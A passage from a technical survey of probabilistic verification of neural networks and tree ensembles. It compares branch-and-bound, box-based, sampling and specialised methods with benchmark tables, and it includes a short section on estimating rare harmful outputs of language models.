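The verifier can also split a problem by fixing a ReLU unit as on or off. In the earlier network with units $A$, $B$ and $C$, $C is always on, so after splitting on $A$ and $B$ the network is linear in every part and the verifier can compute the exact probability, 5/8. Splitting into boxes would never give the exact value, because the network's boundary is slanted. But fixing units produces polytopes, which are much harder to measure than boxes.

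*BaB-prob* applies this kind of splitting to probabilities. After each split, it recomputes linear bounds on the output and on each unit's input sum. The probability that a few linear inequalities all hold gives a lower bound on the probability of a branch, and looser inequalities give an upper bound. It always works on the branch with the widest gap between these two bounds.

The method has two rules for choosing which unit to split next. The first goes through the network layer by layer, so every earlier unit is already settled and the bounds on the chosen unit are exact. The second picks the unit whose split it estimates will tighten the output bounds most. The first rule worked better on fully connected networks and the second on convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition and can have tens of thousands of units in a layer.

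*BaB-prob* reports tests on networks from VNN-COMP 2025, a competition for yes/no verifiers. They range from control networks with two inputs to residual networks that classify colour images with 3,072 inputs. Each tool had two minutes per problem to decide whether a network keeps its answer with probability at least 0.95 when normally distributed noise disturbs an input. The table shows the share of problems solved, and the last column uses the better of the two splitting rules. PROVEN is an older method that computes linear bounds once and never splits.

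| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV (splits inputs) | BaB-prob (splits units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35% | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| relusplitter (digits) | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Splitting inputs works better on the networks with four or five inputs, and splitting units works better on those with 30 or more. Little of the result in the CIFAR-100 row comes from splitting, which added only eight percentage points to the 49% of problems that PROVEN solved in a fraction of a second.

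Depth and width still affect how many problems the tool solves when it splits on units. With the layer-by-layer rule, it solved every problem on handwritten-digit networks with two layers of 1,024 units, 93% on those with six layers and 57% on those with ten.

### Using samples to place the boxes

Li and colleagues also use boxes but choose them more carefully. Their method draws random inputs from the most probable undecided region. If some of the outputs are safe and others unsafe, it keeps mostly the inputs whose outputs lie near the safety boundary. It then fits a regression tree to the kept inputs. The leaves of the tree become the new boxes, called probabilistic hulls, and CROWN checks each one. The samples only determine where to cut the region, so an unlucky sample can slow the method but cannot invalidate the bounds.

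The hull method was compared with ProbStar on ACAS Xu and on the rocket landing controller. It stopped refining regions at the same minimum probabilities as ProbStar. The times were measured with parallel computing.

| Problem | Inputs | Hulls: gap | Hulls: seconds | ProbStar: gap | ProbStar: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, nine networks | 5 | 0.015 to 0.076 | 47 to 386 | 0.046 to 0.120 | 145 to 747 |
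| Rocket lander, four problems | 9 | 0.08 to 0.65 | 13 to 34 | 0.36 to 0.83 | 117 to 225 |

The gaps were smaller than ProbStar's in every case. The comparison of parallel times favours the new method because only it ran on a graphics processor, but it was also faster without parallel computing. Li and colleagues chose their settings for ACAS Xu by trying 250 combinations on network 1-6, and the gap shrank most relative to ProbStar's on that same network, so the results for the other eight networks are a better guide.

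One can also combine the two tools' bounds. For network 2-2, the hulls give a safe probability between 0.924 and 0.992, and ProbStar gives one between 0.893 and 0.980. If both are correct, the true value lies between 0.924 and 0.980, a narrower range than either tool gives alone.

The hull method also beat a basic form of branch and bound, which always halves a box along its longest side. This basic version timed out after two hours on all nine ACAS Xu networks. On versions of these networks with tanh units, which ProbStar cannot handle, basic branch and bound left gaps of 0.016 to 0.232, usually after running for the full 30 minutes allowed. The hulls left gaps of 0.014 to 0.078 in 1 to 22 minutes. PV's splitting rule is better than halving the longest side, so these results do not show how the hulls would compare with PV at its best.

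With nine inputs, halving the gap multiplies the number of boxes by about 256, so better placement alone will probably not make boxes practical for networks with dozens of inputs.

### How many samples does an estimate need?

A sampling tool estimates a probability by the share of random inputs for which the property holds. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance $\delta$ that this share is off by more than $\varepsilon$. It guarantees this accuracy with

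$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. For an error of 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, $n$ is 38,005. The number of inputs and the size of the model do not appear in the formula. A small network that handles a million inputs a second needs about 0.04 seconds, including the networks on which exact solvers take hours.

Raising the confidence requires relatively few extra samples. An auditor who wants 99.9% confidence in 1,000 such estimates at once needs about 72,500 samples, less than twice as many as for one estimate. Reducing the error by a factor of ten requires 100 times as many samples, so a single estimate needs 3.8 million samples for an error of 0.001 and 380 million for an error of 0.0001.

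Sampling also works for any model one can run and any prior one can draw from. It tests the deployed program itself, including its rounding errors.

In practice, *BaB-prob* estimates the probabilities of its branches by sampling, and it reports confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems. Plain sampling can also reach this confidence. If a network keeps its answer with probability 0.99 and the required probability is 0.95, about 4,000 random inputs will almost always be enough to establish that the network meets the requirement. The published experiments do not compare *BaB-prob* with plain sampling, so they leave open whether splitting the problem into branches helps. The splitting would be more valuable if the tool computed its probabilities with guaranteed error bounds.

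Rare failures are harder to exclude. If a model fails with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. To exclude a failure rate of one in a million or more with 99.9% confidence, we need

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln(1 - 10^{-6})} \approx 6.9 \text{ million}$$

samples without a single failure. That takes seven seconds at a million a second, but 80 days for a model that needs one second per input. Rare preconditions cause a similar problem. If the property concerns one applicant in 10,000, collecting 38,005 relevant samples takes about 380 million draws, unless one can sample from that group directly.

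A model could pass any number of samples and still have an undiscovered failure. Bound propagation can sometimes prove in a single step that a property holds throughout a region, so the probability of failure there is exactly zero.

### Mapping where a property holds

An engineer who wants to repair a model needs to know where it fails as well as how often. The inputs that lead to a given output form its preimage. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) describes RF-ProVe, a tool that uses boxes to approximate the preimage and provides statistical guarantees.

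The method labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network, trains a collection of shallow decision trees on them, and keeps each leaf (a box in the input space) in which every sample has the desired output. It then tests each box with new samples and discards any box that contains a counterexample. If 1,379 new samples in a box all have the desired output, the formula used for rare failures gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box's volume does too. On the two harder control tasks, this extra test reduced the share of the returned volume with the wrong output from 3.4–3.5% to 0.3%.

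The table compares RF-ProVe with an exact method and with PREMAP, whose boxes contain no errors. Coverage is the share of the preimage that the boxes contain.

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
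| Dubins rejoin, a control task | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubins rejoin, a control task | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

In the PREMAP row for collision avoidance, covering the final 9% of the preimage to get an exact answer took about 500 times as long as covering the rest. Partial coverage still gives a lower bound on the probability if the boxes contain no errors. For example, if the true probability is 0.6, 90% coverage proves that it is at least 0.54.

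RF-ProVe's guarantee is somewhat weaker than Marzari and colleagues claim. The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, but the tool may test thousands of boxes, and a few bad ones can pass by chance. To be 99.9% confident about 1,000 boxes at once, it would need 2,757 samples per box. The tool also accepts a box without drawing new samples if it already contains enough training samples, even though the tree selected that box because those samples agreed. Always drawing new samples would fix this second problem with little extra computation, and the measured errors were still below the permitted 0.5%.

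### What does exactness add when the prior is uncertain?

Suppose the true input distribution and the prior differ by at most 0.02 in the probability they give to any set of inputs. If the exact result is 0.96, the true value lies between 0.94 and 0.98. With bounds of 0.955 and 0.965 instead, it lies between 0.935 and 0.985. The bounds are nearly as informative as the exact result and may take a tiny fraction of the time to compute.

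Priors estimated from data usually have errors of this order. Morettin and colleagues fitted the prior for their income classifier to 10,000 examples. In a sample of that size, the observed frequency of an event with probability 1/2 has a standard error of 0.005. Within a group that makes up a fifth of the population, the standard error is about 0.011, and no solver can remove these errors. Running the network on the 10,000 examples would also give an estimate of its acceptance rate with the same standard error, without a prior, an encoding or a solver.

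Exactness is worth more when the prior is known by design, such as when a random number generator produces the noise or when the question is what share of a finite set of inputs has some property. Exactness also helps when comparing two models that differ very little. If one passes with probability 0.9500 and the other with 0.9502, an error of 0.01 hides the difference, but exact values under the same prior show it.

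A result without sampling error is also harder to manipulate. A company that narrowly fails a randomized test could repeat it with new random numbers until it passes. Exact values and guaranteed bounds prevent this equally well. If the bounds are tight, an exact value adds only the remaining digits and a verdict in the rare case where the probability equals the threshold. Its advantage over sampling is certainty, which matters most for rare failures and for disputes between parties who do not trust each other.

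### Rare outputs of language models

Exact computation over realistic inputs is not available for large language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of real prompts that an exact solver could integrate. Sampling still works for common behaviour, and 38,005 prompts are enough for an error of 0.01 here too. But an output that occurs once in a billion prompts will almost certainly not appear in a sample of that size.

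One way to estimate the probability of such an output is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the output more common and corrects for the change with weights. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer only if three particular words appear in three particular places, each with probability 1/1,000. The probability of the answer is then $10^{-9}$. If we draw each of the three words with probability 1/2 instead, one prompt in eight produces the answer, and each such prompt gets the weight

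$$\frac{(1/1{,}000)^3}{(1/2)^3} = 8 \times 10^{-9}.$$

The average weight is $10^{-9}$, the correct value, and 1,000 samples estimate it with a standard error of about 8%. The difficulty is finding the right words. If the search misses a second set of three words that also triggers the answer, those words will almost never appear in the sample. The estimate will then usually be about half the true value, with nothing in the data to show the error.

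Another approach uses the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. It measures how far the harmful token's score falls below the highest score on ordinary prompts, fits a distribution to these differences, and extrapolates to the point where the harmful token would score highest. If the difference is normal with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1, the probability is about $10^{-9}$. The sample doesn't need to contain a harmful output, but the estimate is very sensitive to the fit. Raising the standard deviation by 5% makes the estimated probability 5.6 times as large, and the true distribution may not be normal so far from its mean.

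## Should verifiers concentrate on particular models and properties?

Besides accepting a less precise answer, one can speed up verification by building a verifier that exploits the structure of a single kind of model or property. Morettin and colleagues designed their framework to cover as many models and properties as possible, but they write that practical algorithms "need to trade off generality for scalability". The evidence so far suggests that supporting many properties slows a verifier only a little, while exploiting a model's convenient structure can make it much faster.

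### What a specialized algorithm can exploit

Exact verification is #P-hard for forests, binarized networks and ReLU networks, so nobody expects one algorithm to be fast on every such model. But #P-hardness only means that some models in a class are hard to verify. A narrower class can exclude those models, as the class of single decision trees does.

A specialized algorithm can also use geometry that a general solver does not use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, looked for the smallest change to an input that alters an ensemble's prediction. Earlier work used mixed-integer linear programming, a general optimization method that takes exponential time on this problem. Chen and colleagues instead drew a graph with one point per leaf. Each leaf has a box, the region of inputs that reach it, and a line connects two leaves of different trees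 if their boxes overlap. If every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a common point, so some input can reach any set of mutually connected leaves with one from each tree. The algorithm therefore only has to compare leaves in pairs to find these combinations.

General polytopes do not have this property. For example, three long, thin strips can form a triangle in which each pair overlaps but no point lies in all three. A solver that treats a tree's tests as arbitrary linear inequalities therefore cannot use the shortcut.

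On ten data sets, the tree algorithm was hundreds of times faster than the general method. For large ensembles, it gives a lower bound on the smallest change instead of the exact value, so part of the speedup probably comes from the weaker answer.

### The case for one general framework

Morettin and colleagues argue for general verifiers, partly because a system has to satisfy several properties at once. In their income classifier, for example, FairSquare could have found the unfairness but not the failure of monotonicity. They also attribute much of the success of model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software designs, to algorithms that work for any property and any system.

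Another argument is that real systems combine several models, and a tool for single networks cannot verify such a system directly. In one example, a camera controls a gate using two networks, one that judges whether the person is authorized and one that estimates the distance. A simple rule then opens the gate if an authorized person is at most four metres away.

Verifying two networks separately still bounds the probability that both are right. Suppose the first is right with probability 0.98 and the second with probability 0.97. Both are then right with probability at most 0.97, and at least 0.95 because the chance that either is wrong is at most the sum of their error rates, 0.05. A joint computation would find the exact value, but it would have to cover two image networks at once, which is far beyond any exact solver. Adding error rates stops working when one model's output is another's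 input, because the verifier then needs the distribution of the intermediate values.

The remaining argument is that techniques developed for one model can help with others. Bound propagation was developed for neural networks, but it sped up Morettin and colleagues' solver far more on forests than on the network, except at the smallest radius. This supports the argument, but the experiment doesn't show that the faster solver beats one built for trees. Dedicated tree tools such as VoTE already get much the same effect by dropping a branch as soon as its box is empty.

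A second technique, similar to one from work on ReLU networks, uses sampling to order the parts of a split problem. It transferred less well. It helped on the network at the larger radii, but on forests it was slower than a random order.

Even slow general solvers could also help developers find bugs in fast specialized tools. Two specialized tools for binarized networks once gave results that differed by a factor of two on the same small problems. An independent general solver could resolve such discrepancies on small cases.

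### A general algorithm against dedicated ones

Specializing is not always worthwhile, because a general tool can outperform dedicated ones on their own problems. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) report this in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, the published version of the work on PV. PV accepts any requirement that combines several probabilities by arithmetic and monotone functions, including fairness ratios. It was faster than FairSquare, which handles only fairness. ProVe_SLR handles only uniformly distributed inputs, and PV reached useful bounds much sooner than ProVe_SLR computed an exact answer.

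The results against ε-ProVe, the sampling tool dedicated to uniform inputs, were more mixed. In 13 of 36 cases, Boetius and colleagues obtained a tighter upper bound in less time. In the other 23 cases, ε-ProVe was faster or its bound was at least as tight.

These comparisons reflect differences in technique more than differences in generality. Restricting FairSquare to fairness did not make its task easier, because checking fairness still requires computing acceptance probabilities, which it did with a slow logic solver. A fairness tool built on PV's bounding methods might be as fast as PV. ProVe_SLR already uses similar methods, but much of the speed difference between them comes from the kind of answer each gives, since ProVe_SLR has to settle every region, whereas PV can stop early.

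PV is also general only in the properties it can verify. It accepts neural networks but not trees, and it slows down sharply beyond a handful of inputs. Its success is a good reason not to build a separate tool for every property, but it doesn't show that one tool can serve every model.

### Forests that are easy to verify

One can train a model to suit the verifier instead of adapting the verifier to the model. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) call this verifiable learning in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*. They consider yes/no robustness, meaning whether an attacker who may change an input by at most $k$ can alter a forest's majority vote. This problem is NP-complete for general forests, so no polynomial-time algorithm is expected.

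The difficulty comes from trees with similar thresholds. Suppose one tree tests whether a feature exceeds 10 and another tests whether it exceeds 12. The feature is 11, and the attacker can change it by up to 2. Lowering it to 9 causes an error in the first tree and raising it to 13 causes one in the second, but no single change causes both errors. A verifier that checks each tree separately would miss this conflict.

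Calzavara and colleagues rule out such conflicts by requiring forests to be "large-spread", meaning that thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than $2k$ apart. The attacker can then move each feature across the thresholds of at most one tree, so attacks on different trees use different features and cannot conflict.

The verifier only has to find the smallest change that fools each tree, sort these changes, and check whether the attacker can fool a majority of the trees within the allowed total change. Suppose that fooling five trees takes changes of 0.5, 0.7, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4, and that the changes to all features may add up to at most 2. The three smallest changes add up to 2.3, so the attacker cannot flip the majority vote. For $m$ trees with $N$ nodes in total, the running time grows as $N + m \log m$.

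Calzavara and colleagues train such a forest by training an ordinary one and then pruning it until the thresholds are far enough apart. They could verify the pruned forests in seconds on four public data sets. These forests were more robust than ordinary ones but less accurate on undisturbed inputs, a loss that Calzavara and colleagues call acceptable.

The loss is likely to be worse when there are few features. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and $k$ is 0.05, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.1 apart, so at most ten trees can use that feature. A forest of 100 trees then needs at least ten features for every tree to make even one test.

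*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) points out that the polynomial-time result also assumes one vote per tree. In a boosted model, trees contribute different amounts to a total score. An attacker who can change the input only by a limited total amount then has to choose the trees that shift the score most for the least change, which is a knapsack problem.

Although the published result concerns yes/no robustness, the large-spread condition would also make some exact probabilities easy to compute. Suppose random noise changes each feature independently by at most $k$. Near a given input, each feature can affect at most one tree, so the trees' votes are independent. If noise makes three trees vote wrongly with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the majority is wrong with probability

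$$0.014 + 0.024 + 0.054 + 0.006 = 0.098.$$

The first three terms are the cases with exactly two wrong votes, and the last is the case with three. With more trees, the dynamic programme for counting votes gives the answer in about $m^2$ steps. This works only near one input, because over the whole input space several trees can depend on the same feature, and their votes are then no longer independent.

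### Binarized networks trained for sparsity

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained image classifiers to be easier for a satisfiability solver to verify, using two methods that simplify each neuron's threshold test.

One method removes connections evenly across the layers. An earlier method removed about as many connections overall but left the convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights across the image, fairly dense. On a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, removing connections evenly cut the average solving time from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 97.4%.

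The other method penalizes high thresholds during training. If a neuron's output is settled once more than three inputs are on, the solver can often determine it early. On a larger network for classifying digits, the penalty reduced the average threshold from 148 to 2.7 and the solving time from over 40 minutes to 0.005 seconds, while accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same penalty reduced accuracy much more, from 53.9% to 35.2%.

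The next table compares the larger binarized networks with ordinary ReLU networks of the same architecture. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and an attacker may change each one by up to the stated amount. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly whatever changes the attacker makes within that limit.

| Images | Change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Seconds per image |
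|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits | 0.1 | binarized | 97.5% | 91.7% | 0.11 |
| digits | 0.1 | ReLU | 99.0% | 95.6% | 157 |
| digits | 0.3 | binarized | 96.4% | 77.6% | 0.12 |
| digits | 0.3 | ReLU | 97.5% | 59.6% | 204 |
| CIFAR10 | 2/255 | binarized | 47.4% | 30.5% | 0.18 |
| CIFAR10 | 2/255 | ReLU | 61.4% | 41.4% | 366 |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | binarized | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0.18 |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | ReLU | 42.8% | 19.8% | 422 |

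The binarized network has the higher verified accuracy in two of the four comparisons, but this may only reflect the time limit. When checking the ReLU network on digits with changes of 0.3, the solver ran out of time on 24.1% of the images. If all of those images were robust, the ReLU network's verified accuracy would be 83.7%.

Binarized networks also avoid the rounding errors that exact verifiers for ordinary networks ignore. Jia and Rinard note that an attacker can use those errors to construct inputs that fool a network the verifier has declared robust.

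All these results are for yes/no questions. Sparsity should also help with exact counting, because a neuron with fewer inputs and a lower threshold has a smaller decision diagram. But Jia and Rinard did not test how much sparsity would shrink the diagram for a whole layer.

### Using the structure of one system

A neuro-symbolic system, such as the camera and gate, uses neural networks to recognize objects and explicit rules to reason about them. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*, Manginas and colleagues (2025) study systems whose networks output probabilities that the rules then combine. They prove that exact verification combines the difficulty of searching for a bad input with that of counting, so they compute guaranteed bounds instead.

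The method turns the rules into a circuit of sums and products, then passes bounds through the networks and on through the circuit. Suppose that under any small disturbance of the camera image, one network gives a probability between 0.90 and 0.97 that the person is authorized, and the other gives a probability between 0.80 and 0.95 that the person is close enough. If the rule multiplies the two, the result lies between 0.72 and 0.92, so a gate that opens above 0.5 opens for every such disturbance. The probabilities here express the system's confidence, while the property being verified is yes/no, because it has to hold for every disturbed image.

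Morettin and colleagues propose a different combination, in which a network forms part of the property. For example, a network that detects stop signs could define the precondition in "if a stop sign is ahead, the car slows down". The verifier would compute how often this property holds over camera images. They leave this approach for future work, and the answer would be only as reliable as the detector.

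In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use the algorithm that a particular network has learned to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. Their networks are small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, trained to output the largest number in a sequence. Accuracy over uniformly random sequences is a probability, so these are guaranteed bounds in the sense used here.

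With 64 possible numbers and sequences of four, running the model on all 16.8 million sequences gives the exact accuracy. With sequences of ten there are about $10^{18}$, so a proof has to treat many of them together. For example, it could group sequences by their largest value and next largest distinct value, which gives only 2,080 groups. If the network mostly attends to the largest number and copies it to the output, the proof can bound the worst effect of the other numbers in each group. Suppose these bounds prove the output correct for every group except those where the two values differ by 1. For sequences of four, the proven groups contain $63^4 + 1$ sequences, so the accuracy is at least 93.9%.

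Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs required more understanding of how the model works, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small, patternless deviations from the ideal algorithm, because a short proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel out. The same group followed up with *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), which studied a model that adds numbers as on a clock face and bounded a layer of ReLU units by interpreting it as numerical integration. In both cases researchers first had to work out the learned algorithm, so the method does not yet extend to a model that nobody understands.

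### Three worked choices

Suppose a lender uses six features and must show that a protected group's acceptance rate is at least 0.8 times everyone else's. A single decision tree is the best model to start with, because the verifier can compute the exact ratio almost instantly when the prior is a density estimation tree. The verifier can also prove that a higher income never turns acceptance into refusal by checking every pair of leaves.

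Even an exact ratio depends on the data used to estimate the prior. Suppose the acceptance rates are 0.40 and 0.48, so the ratio is 0.83 and the model passes. If the lender estimated the prior from 10,000 applicants, 2,000 of them in the group, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.88. The lender should report this interval along with the exact value. If a small neural network predicts repayment much better than the tree, the lender could realistically use guaranteed bounds instead, since PV can handle six features.

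For a small controller, such as one of the ACAS Xu networks, guaranteed bounds on the violation rate are more practical than the exact rate. Suppose a network passes if it violates a safety rule on at most 1% of uniformly distributed states. In Boetius and colleagues' tests, one minute of computation showed that network 5-8 fails, with a violation rate of at least 1.55%. After an hour, the bounds also showed that network 4-3 fails and network 4-9 passes. Computing the exact rates took hours longer and would not change any of these results.

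A uniform distribution is a poor model of actual flights, however, because the controller's actions influence which states come next. Morettin and colleagues leave such sequential systems for future work. If a violation could cause a crash, engineers need a yes/no proof for the states in which the controller will operate. The boxes that PV has already proved safe could help, because the aircraft could use the network inside them and switch to a simpler backup controller outside them.

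Nobody can write down the true distribution of images for an image classifier, and exact integration over hundreds of pixels is infeasible anyway. A realistic approach is to verify robustness around each test image and treat the test images as a random sample. This is practical for handwritten digits with a sparse binarized network, which takes 0.11 seconds to verify per image, or about 19 minutes for 10,000 test images. If 91.7% of them pass, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true pass rate within 2 percentage points of that figure with 99.9% confidence, provided the network was not trained or tuned on those images.

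For the ReLU network in the table, the same check would take about 18 days. Testing only 1,000 images would take less than two days, but the margin would grow to about 6 points. For colour photographs, the sparse network loses too much accuracy to be useful. It is better there to use an ordinary network, replace the attacker with random noise, and estimate by sampling how often the classification changes.
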